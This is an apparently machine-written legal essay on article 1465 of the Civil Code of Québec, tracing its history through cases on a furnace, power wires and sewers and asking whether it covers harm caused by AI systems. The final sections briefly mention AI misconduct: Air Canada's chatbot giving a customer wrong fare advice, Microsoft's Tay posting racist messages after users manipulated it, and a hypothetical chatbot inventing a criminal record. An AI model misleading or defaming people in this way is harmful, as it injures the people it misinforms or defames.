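# Article 1465 of the Civil Code of Québec and liability for harm caused by AI

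## What article 1465 says and where it came from

Article 1465 of the Civil Code of Québec requires the person in charge of a thing to pay for injuries it causes, unless that person proves they were not at fault. It applies, for example, when a boiler bursts or a live wire falls and hurts someone. The article is part of the law of extracontractual liability, which covers harm done outside any contract and which common-law countries call tort. Its central idea comes from the French Civil Code of 1804, and judges developed most of the rule in cases about a furnace, electric wires and a sewer. Lawyers now ask whether it already covers AI systems that act without direct human control.

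Private law in Québec is based on a code, an enacted text that covers ordinary dealings between private persons, including property, contracts and inheritance. *Civil Code of Québec*, by Eaton and Le May, traces the present Code, in effect since 1994, to the Civil Code of Lower Canada of 1866 (Lower Canada is an old name for the province). A Québec court starts from an article of the Code and treats earlier judgments as interpretations of it.

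For most claims that article is 1457. In the English text on the website of the Assemblée nationale du Québec, the province's legislature, everyone must observe the rules of conduct that circumstances, usage or law impose, so as not to injure others. A person "endowed with reason" who fails in this duty must repair the resulting harm. A victim therefore normally has to prove a fault, an injury, and a causal link between them. The last paragraph of article 1457 adds that a person must also answer, "in certain cases", for the act of things in his custody, and article 1465 is the general rule for those cases. Here is its full wording, clause by clause, with the French from the Éditeur officiel du Québec (1991), the province's official publisher:

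| Part of the rule | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | "The custodian of a thing" | « Le gardien d'un bien » |
| What that person owes | "is bound to make reparation for injury" | « est tenu de réparer le préjudice » |
| For what | "resulting from the autonomous act of the thing," | « causé par le fait autonome de celui-ci, » |
| The way out | "unless he proves that he is not at fault." | « à moins qu'il prouve n'avoir commis aucune faute. » |

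A thing is anything a person can own, though it is disputed whether this includes pure software. An autonomous act is one in which the thing itself causes the harm, without direct human intervention. The custodian, often the owner, is whoever had the power to supervise, direct and control the thing when the harm occurred.

The last clause creates a presumption of fault, so the court treats the custodian as at fault unless he proves that he took reasonable care. The victim still has to prove the injury, that an autonomous act of the thing caused it, and that the defendant was the custodian. The presumption matters most when nobody can work out what went wrong, because under article 1457 that uncertainty usually defeats the victim's claim. The article does not impose strict liability, because a custodian can avoid liability by proving reasonable care.

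### A phrase nobody used

Under article 1384 of the French Code of 1804, a person was liable for damage he caused himself and for damage caused by persons in his charge or things in his custody. The drafters seem to have meant very little by the words about things. In *La responsabilité du fait des choses inanimées en droit français*, Piret (1958) reads them as introducing the specific rules that followed, on parents, employers, teachers, animals and collapsing buildings. He reports that courts and scholars gave them no effect of their own for about sixty-five years.

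Industrial accidents changed that. According to Piret, the new theory came from a Brussels prosecutor named Faider, in a case where a boiler explosion had killed or injured many workers. There was no compensation statute, and existing case law required the workers to prove their employer's fault. Faider argued that the law presumed the employer at fault because he was the boiler's custodian. A Brussels court agreed in 1871. The court of appeal also made the employer pay, but only after working hard to find actual faults in his conduct. Belgium's highest court rejected Faider's theory in 1889.

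France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, accepted it on 16 June 1896 in *Teffaine*, a case about a mechanic killed in a boiler explosion. Its civil chamber presumed that the custodian was at fault, so the victim's side no longer had to prove it. The French online law school UNJF notes that the statute of 9 April 1898 then removed work accidents from this part of the law. The presumption remained, and French courts later made much greater use of it in road accident cases.

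The commissioners who drafted the 1866 Code for Lower Canada worked from the French text and altered it. Their article 1054 made a person responsible for damage caused by the fault of persons under his control and, with no mention of fault, "by things which he has under his care". A later paragraph exempted from liability, in "the above cases", anyone who could show that he "was unable to prevent the act which has caused the damage". The matching paragraph in the French Code protected parents, teachers and artisans by name. In article 1054 it was unclear whether "the above cases" included damage caused by things, and judges argued about it for decades.

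### The furnace: *Shawinigan Carbide v. Doucet*

At first, Québec courts read article 1054 as French courts had read the equivalent French article, and a victim who could not prove fault lost. A comment in the McGill Law Journal on a later fire case, *Prevost et Dupont Construction Limited v. H. Bouthilier*, dates the first departure to 1905, in *McArthur v. Dominion Cartridge*, where a cartridge-making machine had exploded and injured a worker. The Privy Council in London, then the last court of appeal for Canada, held that exact proof of fault was unnecessary when an accident happened too quickly for anyone to see its cause. A jury could infer fault from the surrounding facts. Fault still had to be proved, but the standard of proof was less strict.

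The courts were under considerable pressure to make such rulings. In *On the Edge of Many Empires*, a history of employers' liability in Québec, Girard finds that reported industrial accidents rose tenfold in the two decades after 1888. Workers won between 72% and 78% of reported cases in the Québec courts but only 53% in the Supreme Court of Canada, where common-law judges outnumbered civil-law judges by four to two. J. C. Lamothe, a lawyer sympathetic to the workers, wrote in 1905 that the courts used a "humane fiction" to find a fault in the employer, or even to create one.

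Jean Doucet's case reached the Supreme Court of Canada (1909). Doucet worked nights at a calcium carbide plant in Shawinigan Falls. Every hour he and a helper drained an electric furnace through holes in its base, cleaned the holes and plugged them with wet mortar. On 21 July 1906, while he was pushing a plug into place with an iron rod, there was an explosion, and a jet of burning carbide destroyed his sight. The company's superintendent testified that he did not know how it had happened. The trial judge awarded Doucet $4,000. A reviewing court set the award aside because, in its view, Doucet himself had control of the furnace and had not shown that the company was at fault. The Court of King's Bench restored the award.

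The Supreme Court upheld the award. The majority inferred negligence from the explosion and its circumstances, much as in *McArthur*, without needing article 1054. Some accounts start a new period of Québec law with this decision, although no majority of the five judges held that the article itself presumed fault. Chief Justice Fitzpatrick and Justice Anglin thought it did, Justices Girouard and Duff thought it did not, and Justice Idington expressed no opinion.

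Fitzpatrick relied on the recent French decisions and on the principle that, in fairness, whoever profits from a dangerous machine should expect to repair the harm it does. He observed that the drafters of the 1804 Code could not have foreseen what industry would do with steam and electricity. He also asked why the owner of a machine should be better off than the owner of an animal, whom the Code already made responsible without mentioning fault.

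Anglin's opinion is more instructive because his conclusion depended on the presumption. He accepted that something must have been defective, since a furnace in proper order does not explode. But the evidence did not show that the company could have discovered the defect with reasonable care, so Doucet would have lost if the law had required proof of fault. Anglin based the presumption on the drafting. The commissioners had used "fault" in the words about persons but not in the words about things, and he took the difference to be deliberate.

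Duff replied that if this reading was right, everyone concerned had been wrong for forty years, including the commissioners, the legislature and the courts of appeal. As a matter of history, his objection is hard to answer, because the commissioners bracketed the places where they meant to change the law, and Anglin conceded that article 1054 had no brackets. The presumption looks much more like something judges created for an industrial society than something the drafters of 1866 had in mind.

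The judgment came too late to do much for workers. Québec's first workers' compensation statute took effect on 1 January 1910, less than three months later, and provided no-fault compensation for accidents in most industrial settings. A 1931 statute abolished workers' civil actions for such accidents. Householders brought the next major case under article 1054.

### The wires and the sewer

In December 1912 an ice storm hit the outskirts of Québec City. Wind tore a branch about nine feet long from a sound tree on private land and carried it about 33 feet onto the lines of the Quebec Railway, Light, Heat and Power Company. The branch pushed a 2,200-volt wire into contact with the wires that supplied houses at about 110 volts. The high-voltage current ran into the houses and burned them down. A householder named Vandry sued, as did four insurance companies that had paid other owners.

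In the Supreme Court of Canada (1916), the company had a respectable defence. The trial judge had found only one fault in the line, an ungrounded transformer, and there had been real doubt whether grounding was safe practice. The wiring inside the houses, which was not the company's responsibility, was poor. Justice Davies, dissenting with Duff, thought nobody could have anticipated the accident. The majority of three held the company liable under article 1054 because it had not shown that it was unable to prevent the escape of current. A storm of this kind was foreseeable, and a safer system could have provided against it.

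The company appealed to the Privy Council and lost again in *Quebec Railway v. Vandry* (1920). The decision made article 1054 a separate ground of liability for harm caused by things, and victims no longer had to establish fault. As the *Prevost et Dupont* comment explains, the Privy Council settled the old argument about "the above cases" by applying the article's defence to custodians of things, but it made the defence very narrow. A custodian had to prove a fortuitous event, superior force or some other cause not attributable to him. Proving that he had committed no fault was not enough.

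That position lasted two years. In *City of Montreal v. Watt and Scott* (1922), a case about flooding from the city's sewers, Lord Dunedin wrote that the phrase about being unable to prevent the damage meant "unable by reasonable means" and did not denote "an absolute inability". He presented this as an addition to *Vandry*, but it was closer to a reversal, because a person who has used all reasonable means to prevent harm is hard to distinguish from a person who is not at fault. The decision left Québec with a presumption that a defendant could rebut by showing reasonable care.

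*Prevost et Dupont* shows how the softer test worked. In December 1951 plasterers left portable heaters burning overnight in an unfinished building, on the main contractor's instructions. They checked the heaters before leaving, and one of them came back in the evening to check again. The building caught fire early the next morning, and the contractor sued for $4,624.95. The judge was willing to infer that burning coals from a heater had started the fire, so the presumption applied. But he held that the plasterers had used all reasonable means. They could not have put the heaters out without breaking their agreement, and reasonable care did not require them to post a watchman. Under *Vandry* as it stood in 1920, being careful would not have been enough to avoid liability.

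### Where France went instead

French law moved in the other direction. On 22 April 1925 a lorry knocked down and injured a girl, Lise Jand'heur. The lower court refused to apply article 1384. It reasoned that the accident was not the act of a thing, because a person had been driving and nobody had shown a defect in the lorry. On 13 February 1930 the combined chambers of the Cour de cassation overruled it. They held, in the text that Piret reproduces, that the law applies whether or not a human hand was operating the thing, and that the thing need not have an inherent defect. They replaced the presumption of fault with a "presumption of responsibility", which the custodian could rebut only by proving a fortuitous event, superior force or an outside cause not attributable to the custodian. Proving an absence of fault was not enough.

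This is very nearly what the Privy Council had held in *Vandry* ten years earlier, so Québec reached the French position first and then moved away from it. The French rule, now in article 1242, has exceptions. Fire insurers alarmed by the rule's growth prompted a 1922 statute that requires the victim of a fire that began in someone else's property to prove fault.

### The wording in force since 1994

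Québec's legislature enacted the new Code in 1991 and brought it into force on 1 January 1994. Article 1465 ended several of these arguments. The rule on things, previously half a sentence in a provision mostly about people, now has its own article. A custodian avoids liability under it by proving that he is not at fault. This is the rule from *Watt and Scott* in plainer language, and it excludes both *Vandry* and the French rule. A custodian can still plead superior force under article 1470, as any defendant can, but he needs that defence less because proof of reasonable care is enough.

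Article 1465 added the word "autonomous," which appeared in neither article 1384 nor article 1054. Québec law therefore distinguishes between things that act on their own and things a person is guiding, a distinction the French court refused to draw in *Jand'heur*. If a saw injures someone while a worker is guiding it, the victim will generally have to prove the worker's fault under article 1457, but article 1465 applies if the saw starts up by itself.

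The English version of article 1465 uses the word "act", which is awkward when applied to a thing. Anglin remarked in 1909 that it was "certainly inaccurate" to speak of the "act" of an inanimate thing. He thought the French *fait* gave less trouble; *fait* can mean an event as well as a deed. Neither version specifies how much the thing must do. Courts and commentators have added a requirement they call dynamism, which means that the thing must have moved or otherwise played an active part in the harm.

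## How courts decide what is an autonomous act and who is the custodian

Québec lawyers spoke of the "autonomous act" of a thing long before the legislature put the phrase in the Code. In 1962, the Québec professor Paul-André Crépeau explained the idea to other Canadian lawyers in *Liability for Damage Caused by Things from the Civil Law*. Dunlop (1962), a Toronto colleague, replied from a common-law perspective in *Liability for Damage Caused by Things*.

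Dunlop reports Crépeau's example of a car accident. If the car hits someone while responding to a careless driver's steering, the accident is the driver's act. If the car stops responding to a careful driver, perhaps because a tyre has burst, the accident is an autonomous act of the car. A driver is at the wheel in both cases, so the distinction depends on whether the car was still doing what the driver made it do.

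Car injury claims no longer depend on article 1465. *Revue de la jurisprudence 2018 en droit des obligations* (Gardner, 2019) describes Québec's insurance scheme, which compensates people injured by cars and bars them from suing. Courts read the scheme broadly enough to cover a driver killed when a tree falls on his vehicle. For most other things, a judge still has to separate what a person did from what the thing did.

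### When a person sets the thing off

On the night of 10 October 1942, soldiers trained on an old golf course and a neighbouring farm at Courville, near Québec City. They used about seventy-five thunderflashes, explosives for mock raids. Three weeks later, two boys looking for golf balls found a live thunderflash on the farm. That evening they and some friends burned part of its powder in the street and then lit the rest. One of the friends, Gaston Laperrière, thought it had not caught properly and went to pick it up. It exploded, and he lost his right hand.

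His father sued the federal Crown. In *Laperriere v. The King* (1945), Justice Angers of the Exchequer Court of Canada refused to presume that the army was at fault. He wrote that Article 1054 dealt with damage from the *fait autonome* of a thing, without human intervention, and that this thunderflash would not have exploded if the boy had left it alone.

Angers relied on a line of earlier judgments. Justice Anglin, who had argued for the presumption in *Doucet*, wrote about ten years later that it did not apply to an accident "ascribable to the conduct of the person" who moves, controls or directs the thing. Chief Justice Lamothe of Québec's appeal court said that a thing someone uses carelessly is an instrument in that person's hands, and that the negligence is human. He reserved article 1054 for accidents caused by a defect in the thing, or by the thing itself "without any outside intervention"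 (translated from French).

That last phrase is not quite literal, because only human intervention takes a case outside the rule. In *Vandry* the wind threw a branch onto the wires, and the company was still liable under article 1054. Even a person's handling of the thing is not always enough. Doucet was working on the furnace when it exploded, and Anglin still applied the presumption. His case is easier to reconcile with that of the boys if one asks whether the thing did what people had set it to do. The boys lit an explosive and it exploded, whereas nobody working the furnace was trying to make it blow up.

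Laperrière could not rely on the presumption, but he won the case because his father proved actual negligence. The officers had left a live explosive in a field and had not searched for it, and the quartermaster had not made them account for the thunderflashes he gave them. Angers held the Crown liable but assigned one-third of the responsibility to the boy, who was old enough to have been more careful. In an earlier case, he had assigned two-thirds to a 24-year-old farmer who found a thunderflash while haymaking and lit it.

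### When the thing stays still

The requirement of dynamism also excludes accidents in which the thing played no active part. A tree that falls on a passer-by meets the requirement, but a slippery sidewalk does not, because it stays still while the pedestrian moves. A person who slips on it must therefore prove that somebody failed to look after it.

Some things move only because someone hits them. In May 2025, a man drove his Corvette over a manhole cover in Chicoutimi. A front wheel struck the cover, which lifted, burst a rear tyre and bent the rim. He claimed $2,249.97 from the city. Small-claims arbitrator N'Kaa (2026) dismissed the claim on 6 July 2026 in *Robin Simard c. Ville de Saguenay*.

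A car had made the cover move, so it was debatable whether the act was autonomous. N'Kaa did not discuss this. She held that article 1465 did not apply because the driver had not proved any fault by the city. This reverses the burden of proof under the article. If the cover's movement was an autonomous act and the city was its custodian, the driver did not have to prove fault, and the city had to show that it had been careful.

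The city might have rebutted the presumption. It had received no earlier complaint about the cover, and a crew that inspected it after the claim found it sound and properly seated. But the city's witness said that its covers met an industry standard, which the city never filed. A statute protects municipalities from claims for tyre damage caused by the state of the road, so only the rim was at stake. An arbitrator's award on a written file has little weight as authority, but this one illustrates a practical risk for victims, since a decision-maker who starts with the question of fault may never consider the presumption.

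### Who had custody

The leading illustration of custody is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Lessard v. Hull Electric* (1946). In June 1941, Joseph Marcoux was painting the railway bridge between Hull and Ottawa. While moving the plank he had been sitting on, he touched a 2,200-volt wire and died at once. Hull Electric, which ran trams across the bridge, had put up the wire in 1915. On the bridge, the wire served only to light the company's own terminal in Ottawa. But Hull Electric had sold its lighting and power system to another company in 1928, and the buyer and its successor had since looked after the wire on the Québec side, where Marcoux died.

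A jury awarded his widow and children $18,064. The Court of King's Bench dismissed the claim, and the Supreme Court agreed by three to two. Chief Justice Rinfret wrote that liability for a thing comes from having custody of it, regardless of who owns it. If someone other than the owner has custody, that person is liable and the owner is not. Hull Electric neither owned the wire nor had custody of it. It had sold the wire and had not supervised or maintained that stretch since. Although it was the only user of the electricity at the end of the line, that made it a customer rather than a custodian.

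Justice Rand, dissenting, thought ownership of the wire did not matter. The railway had given Hull Electric permission to have wires on its bridge, and the buyer's wire could stay there only under that permission. The wire was deadly because it was about fifteen inches from the steel that Marcoux was painting, and Hull Electric still had the legal authority to keep it there. Rand would have treated the company as in charge of the wire "in relation to the deceased" and ordered a new trial. He also left open the possibility that the company controlling the current was liable under the same article.

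The majority gave custody to whoever did the everyday work of inspection and repair, while Rand thought custody could also rest on an unused legal power. The majority's test is easier to apply, because a court can find out who sent the repair crews. But a custodian is usually defined as whoever has the *power* to supervise, direct and control, and that wording makes Rand's argument stronger than the result suggests.

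Rand also had to decide whether the wire or the current had killed Marcoux. In an earlier case, an employee died when a workshop that should have received 110 volts suddenly received 2,200. The current was the active thing in that case, and liability depended on who controlled it. Hull Electric could make the same argument about Marcoux's death, since the wire had not moved and the current belonged to someone else. Rand answered that the earlier death came from a sudden surge, while Marcoux's came from a live wire placed where men had to work. The choice between wire and current could therefore decide who the custodian was.

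Owners are still the usual defendants, because most owners control what they own. *Damage caused by a thing*, a guide for condominium owners from the APQ, a property owners' association, describes article 1465 as making the owner liable. That is usually right, but ownership is not the test. A Québec court once held that a tenant who ran a store in a rented building was the only custodian of the sprinklers and their pipes. The landlord owned the pipes, but the tenant was liable when they leaked.

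### Proving reasonable care

The store's tenant lost because he could not show that he had taken reasonable steps to prevent the damage. The building had no watchman, who would normally have found the leak in time to prevent the flood, and the pipes had no alarm, so the tenant could not learn of a leak while the building was empty. The plasterers in *Prevost et Dupont* had no watchman either, but they had checked their heaters, and they escaped liability. Courts do not seem to require any particular precaution, but a custodian who leaves a thing unattended must have taken some precaution against the obvious ways it can go wrong.

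Cities face this problem on a large scale. The fullest recent example is the Cour d'appel du Québec's *Québec (Ville de) c. Équipements Emu ltée* (2015). A forklift dealer had two buildings in Québec City, less than 200 metres from the Lorette River. One of them flooded four times between December 2003 and September 2005, and the last flood, after rain from Hurricane Rita, left 93 centimetres of water in it. The dealer and several insurers sued the city. About twenty other cases in the Superior Court and fifty in the Court of Québec were awaiting the result.

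The city argued that the 2005 rains were exceptional and that the floods would have happened whatever it did. The court-appointed engineer partly supported this. He estimated that rain like that of August 2005 falls about once a century, and he thought that building in the river basin had made little or no difference in a long, steady rain. The first flood was harder to excuse because it followed rain of a kind that falls at least every two years. An ice jam had made the river overflow.

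The city's own files were the main weakness in its defence. Engineers had warned in 1973 against further building on the flood plain, and reports in 1990 and 1993 repeated the concern. Building continued, and the built-up share of the basin rose from 12% in 1973 to between 35% and 40% in 2005. The storm sewer on the dealer's street was designed for a ten-year rain, but since 1990 it had been unable to cope with a two-year one. The trial judge regarded the city as the river's custodian and held it liable in 2011. The Court of Appeal dismissed the city's appeals on 17 August 2015.

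The trial judge described the presumption in article 1465 and noted that a defendant who escapes it may still be liable for a proven fault under article 1457. Because the evidence included decades of warnings, the victims hardly needed the presumption. It would matter much more against a custodian that had kept no records, or whose records only its own staff could interpret.

A city faced with evidence of this kind will naturally plead cost. McCann, in *Cities' and towns' liability in cases of water main breaks*, reports that the Court of Appeal had to consider whether a city's budget is relevant to judging its conduct in *Montréal (Ville de) c. Compagnie d'assurances Coseco*. The question arises because article 1465 allows a defence of reasonable care, so a city can try to argue that replacing every old pipe would cost too much, an argument unavailable under strict liability.

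Victims of a burst water main may also be able to sue under article 1467, which makes the owner of an immovable (a building or other fixed structure) liable for its ruin when that results from a lack of repair or a defect of construction. In 2026 the Court of Appeal decided *Société d'assurance Beneva Inc. c. Ville de Sherbrooke*, about another ruptured water main, under that article. The owner cannot avoid liability by proving reasonable care, but the victim has to prove the lack of repair or the defect, which article 1465 does not require.

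### When the victim has a contract with the custodian

All these rules apply only when no contract between the victim and the custodian covers the harm. Until 1994, this limit was easy to get around. In *Wabasso* (1981), the Supreme Court of Canada had allowed the victim of a broken contract to sue under the extracontractual rules instead, and lawyers did so to benefit from article 1054. Article 1458 of the present Code ended this practice by barring parties to a contract from avoiding the contractual rules to rely on more favourable ones.

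That left open whether article 1465 might apply inside a contract, as part of the contractual rules themselves. Vézina (1996), in *Les articles 1459 à 1469 C.C.Q. et la responsabilité civile contractuelle*, argues that it does not, and that the whole group of articles on harm by other people and by things is extracontractual. Her main opponent, Claude Fabien, another law professor, points out that the headings above these articles do not confine them to people who have no contract with each other. Only article 1468, on safety defects, mentions harm to a "third person", which suggests that the others have no such limit. Article 1434 also makes whatever follows from the law part of every contract, and that could include article 1465.

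Vézina answers the point about article 1468 with its drafting history. The bill had referred to harm to "another", which included the other party to a contract, and legislators changed this to "third person" just before passing the bill. They had already removed a clause that would have sent all bodily injuries to the extracontractual rules. She takes both changes as signs that they wanted to keep contractual and extracontractual liability apart. She also notes that article 1457 refers to the rules on things, while article 1458, its contractual counterpart, does not.

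Her best argument is the example of a railway passenger injured by the autonomous act of an object in the railway's custody. Under article 1465, the railway avoids liability by proving that it was careful. Under article 2037, on contracts of carriage, it must bring the passenger to the destination safely, and proof of care is not enough. If article 1465 took priority, the passenger would lose the stronger protection of article 2037. Letting the passenger choose between the two would restore the choice that article 1458 abolished. She describes the presumption in article 1465 as "très légère" (very light) and thinks that contract law often gives the victim stronger protection.

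Some contracts, however, promise only reasonable care, so the victim has to prove that the other party failed to take it. Vézina suggests that judges can then infer fault from the circumstances, with much the same effect as article 1465. But a judge may decline to infer fault, whereas the presumption in article 1465 is mandatory once its conditions are met. Fabien also foresaw that courts might respond to hard cases by deciding that the harm fell outside the contract. Vézina's reading of the Code is better, but it can leave a paying customer with a heavier burden of proof than a passer-by injured by the same machine.

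### Why treat the act of a thing separately?

Dunlop doubted that the central distinction made sense. If a careful driver's tyre bursts, a common-law lawyer asks whether the driver or a garage neglected the tyre, or whether the manufacturer made it badly, rather than concluding that the car has acted. If none of them did, the accident was nobody's fault. A tree root growing out of the ground seemed to Dunlop a perfect example of a thing acting by itself, but he understood that Québec lawyers did not count it as one. He wanted to know how courts made the distinction and, more importantly, why, because he saw no purpose in "reversing a burden of proof indiscriminately".

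He suggested an answer himself, from the common-law rule of *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". The rule comes from an 1863 case in which a barrel of flour fell out of a window onto a man's head. The man could not say how it fell, but the defendant controlled the building, and the judge thought negligence was the likely explanation. Two years later, another judge said that the defendant must have had management of the thing and that the accident must be of a kind that does not ordinarily happen when people take proper care. Some courts later used the rule openly to help victims who could not know what had happened to them, such as a patient under anaesthetic.

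On this view, Québec courts attribute an injury to the thing when the victim cannot tell whose conduct was responsible, and the custodian then has to explain it. This accounts well for the exploding furnace and also for the thunderflash, since everyone knew how that explosion had happened and the father could point to the officers' mistakes. It works less well for *Lessard*, where the judges treated article 1054 as available if the company had custody of the wire, even though it was clear how Marcoux died. It also works less well for falling trees, because the owner may know no more than the victim about why the tree fell.

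Article 1465 is therefore broader than the purpose Dunlop found for it. The common-law inference applies only when the accident suggests carelessness, but a victim can rely on article 1465 even when the accident is one that careful people sometimes have. Dunlop also found that some common-law decisions required the defendant only to bring the evidence back into balance, while others required him to disprove negligence. Under article 1465, the custodian loses if the evidence about his care is evenly balanced.

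## The case for applying the article to AI systems

The presumption in article 1465 helps victims most when nobody can say what went wrong, which will often be the case when an AI system causes harm. Vermeys (2018), in *La responsabilité civile du fait des agents autonomes*, writes that the article seems "taillée sur mesure" (tailor-made) for autonomous agents, by which he means systems that determine their own actions without anyone intervening. He leaves aside robot vacuum cleaners and most other "smart" appliances, which in his view raise no new legal question.

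Vermeys, a law professor in Montréal, argues that harm caused by an autonomous agent falls under the article. However, he doubts that courts can easily identify the custodian of a learning system, and he thinks a custodian could escape liability too easily.

### Why an AI system is a thing

Québec law classifies everything as either a person or a thing. An AI system has no legal personality, so Vermeys classifies it as a thing. Because someone can own it, it is also a *bien*, the word used in the French version of article 1465. The owner may be someone other than the user. For example, Amazon still owns Alexa, the AI inside the Amazon Echo speaker, after a customer buys the speaker.

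A legislature could make AI systems legal persons, as legislatures did with companies. In 2017 the European Parliament proposed that the European Commission consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons". Vermeys rejects the idea, partly because article 1457 imposes liability only on a person "endowed with reason", and he argues that even a very intelligent system may lack reason.

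Lacroix (2021), in *Portrait-robot de la responsabilité du robot*, considered whether Québec's Charter of human rights and freedoms offers a way around that obstacle. The Charter gives victims a remedy for unlawful interference with their rights, and in her view such interference does not require fault, so a robot's lack of reason might not matter. But the Charter applies only between persons, and she concludes that a robot is an object, which people patent, build, sell and own. She also warns that making robots themselves liable would shield the people who make and use them.

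Air Canada made a similar argument after its online chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could still get a bereavement discount within 90 days after his flight. The airline refused to pay. According to the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine, it argued that the chatbot was a separate entity and that the airline was not responsible for the chatbot's advice. A tribunal outside Québec rejected this argument and ordered a partial refund.

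Software by itself is less clearly a thing. The first part of *Québec's Product Liability Laws and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a bulletin by the law firm Fasken, treats the driving system of a self-driving car as one more feature of the vehicle, like antilock brakes. The car is plainly a thing, so AI built into it causes no difficulty. In the second part, Fasken acknowledges that almost all the cases on article 1465 concern physical things, but reads "thing" broadly enough to include intangible property.

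The bulletin cites *Équipements Emu*, the Court of Appeal's judgment on the Lorette River floods, for this broad reading. That case is weak support for a rule about software because the court did not have to settle the status of intangible things to decide a case about a river. A Superior Court decision in a class action over the video game *Fortnite* is more relevant because the judge treated software as property in the reasoning. The defendants failed to get leave to appeal, so the claim could proceed. If other judges follow that reasoning, Fasken's lawyers think it "possible" that article 1465 covers AI that exists only as software. Their caution is justified because a decision that lets a claim proceed carries less weight than a judgment that upholds one.

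*La responsabilité des biens intelligents* (2023), from another law firm, Lavery, similarly finds that "smart goods", whether immaterial or built into physical objects, seem for now to remain subject to the general law.

### The word Belgium added

Belgium's rule on things descends from the same French article as Québec's, but the Belgian legislature has settled the question of software by limiting the rule to tangible things. Under the code in force since 1 January 2025, the custodian of a *chose corporelle* (tangible thing) is liable without fault for damage caused by a defect in it. Meunier (2026), in *Les systèmes d'intelligence artificielle autonomes mettent-ils en crise les régimes classiques*, a master's thesis from Liège, traces the word *corporelle* to a parliamentary amendment. The bill of March 2023 had referred only to "things".

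According to Meunier, a victim can still use the Belgian rule against the custodian of a self-driving car, a surgical robot or a drone. The rule does not cover a chatbot or a program that recommends medical treatment.

Québec's article does not mention tangibility, which supports applying it to software. But Québec judges could still exclude intangible things, as Belgium's highest court did long before the amendment, when the Belgian text did not mention tangibility either. A narrow rule is also less of a problem in Belgium, because a 2024 European directive on defective products expressly includes software and so gives victims another way to claim.

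### What the victim does not have to prove

Vermeys lists several reasons a self-driving car might fail to stop at an intersection. The brakes may be faulty, or the programmer may have left out the instruction to stop. The car's database may contain nothing like the scene in front of it, or a stranger may have stuck a film over the stop sign that prevents the sensors from recognising it. An investigator can find a mechanical fault, but even the people who programmed a learning system may be unable to explain why it produced a particular result.

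To win under article 1457, the victim would have to work out whether the fault lay with the manufacturer, the programmer, the people who trained the algorithm or the holder of the data. Vermeys thinks dividing responsibility among them would be complex and sometimes impossible. Meunier describes a similar problem in Belgian fault liability, where the victim has no access to the source code, training data or technical documentation, and the company that has them will usually plead trade secrecy.

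Under article 1465, the victim does not have to prove that the custodian was at fault, because the custodian has to prove reasonable care. Dunlop explains that this rule helps victims who cannot tell whose conduct was responsible. That explanation fits an opaque AI system better than a falling tree, at least where the custodian is a company that built the system and kept records of its tests. A customer who only uses the system may know as little about it as the victim does.

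### Can software act without moving?

The hardest step concerns the word "act". According to the treatise by Baudouin, Deslauriers and Moore, which Vermeys quotes, there must be "mobility or dynamism" (translated from French) and no direct human intervention. Crépeau wrote in 1962 that the thing must cause the damage "of its own motion".

AI systems can often meet the condition about human intervention because it excludes only *direct* intervention in causing the injury. A programmer who finished work two years before an accident has not intervened directly in it. Lacroix argues that everything a robot does has a human origin, since people program it, but the same is true of a furnace that people build and light.

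The main obstacle is that lawyers have historically understood autonomy in article 1465 as autonomy of movement and not of "thought", as Vermeys accepts. The word "autonomous" appears in both the article and the term "autonomous agent", but this is very weak evidence that the article covers such agents. Engineers use the word to mean that the system chooses what to do, while the Code's drafters meant that nobody was guiding the thing.

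One of Vermeys's two answers is that dynamism has a wider meaning in law than its dictionary sense of forces tied to mass and movement. The same treatise also describes dynamism as the thing's active role in creating the harm. If an active role is enough, a program that writes and publishes a false accusation meets the requirement even though nothing has moved.

Vermeys also responds that courts and commentators created the requirement, and that the article itself mentions neither mobility nor dynamism. He thinks it would be risky to exclude AI merely because the people who defined autonomy could not have foreseen it.

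The argument from an active role is the better of the two. It fits the older cases. In *Lessard*, the wire that killed Joseph Marcoux was hanging still, yet the judges treated the rule on things as available against whoever had custody of the wire. Under this argument, the requirement also still excludes a slippery sidewalk and, presumably, a stored document containing a mistake that someone later reads.

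The 1993 commentary on the new Code by Québec's Minister of Justice weakens the argument from the text. The minister described the article as requiring an act attributable to the thing's own dynamism, so a judge could not dismiss the requirement as an academic invention. However, the minister's reference to dynamism leaves room for the wider meaning.

### Old words and new inventions

Vermeys supports both answers with a rule from a textbook on statutory interpretation by Côté, Beaulac and Devinat. A court may apply a legal text to something invented after its adoption if the text's purpose justifies this and its wording is general enough. He thinks applying article 1465 to autonomous agents meets both conditions.

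The wording of article 1465 is the easier test for AI systems to meet, because "thing" and "autonomous act" are general terms. "Injury" is also broad, since article 1457 covers bodily, moral and material injury.

The article's purpose is more debatable. Lavery traces the rule to the industrial revolution, when defective tools caused a growing number of workplace accidents. A judge could conclude from this history that the article is meant for dangerous physical objects, which would exclude a chatbot, or that it is meant to help people injured by complicated things in someone else's charge.

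The rule's history supports the broader reading. In *Doucet*, Chief Justice Fitzpatrick applied an idea from the Code of 1804 to an electric furnace, and judges later extended it to power lines, sewers and a river. Extending it to software would continue this pattern, but it would be a larger step because the earlier cases all involved physical things.

This adaptability is also a reason not to write a special statute too soon. Vermeys gives the example of a 2013 law in the District of Columbia that, as he reads it, puts responsibility for a self-driving car's accident on the person in the "control seat". The law did not provide for driverless taxis or cars without a steering wheel, and he concludes that its wording would have banned them. Utah passed a law on digital signatures in 1995 and repealed it in 2006, partly because it required people to use a badly chosen technology. Lacroix also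 warns against legislating on impulse and wants rules to follow experience. A general article avoids these mistakes, but judges have to work out the details case by case, at the expense of the people suing.

### Four examples

Vermeys considers a driverless car that hits a pedestrian and an assembly-line robot that injures a worker. Both machines move, and there may be no one guiding them at the moment of the accident, so they satisfy even the narrow reading of dynamism.

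Yet victims need the article least in these cases. Québec's car insurance scheme would compensate the pedestrian and bar a lawsuit. The worker would normally claim workers' compensation. Article 1465 would be more useful to a visitor the robot struck during a factory tour.

Defamation by a chatbot is harder to fit within the article, and the victim may have no compensation scheme to turn to. The claim fails if dynamism means movement, but if it means an active role, the result depends on what the user did. Someone who tells a chatbot to write lies about a neighbour is using it as an instrument, much as the boys at Courville set off the thunderflash themselves. But if a user asks a neutral question and the chatbot invents a criminal record for the neighbour, no human chose those words, and the case for an autonomous act is strong. Lavery foresees that courts may struggle to separate the user's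 part from the algorithm's.

Vermeys's example falls between the two. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in 2016, and within a day it was posting racist messages because users had bombarded it with offensive ones. He points out that the algorithm had worked perfectly. Because the users had set out to corrupt Tay, a custodian could attribute the posts to them. The victim could reply that influencing Tay without writing its posts was not direct intervention.

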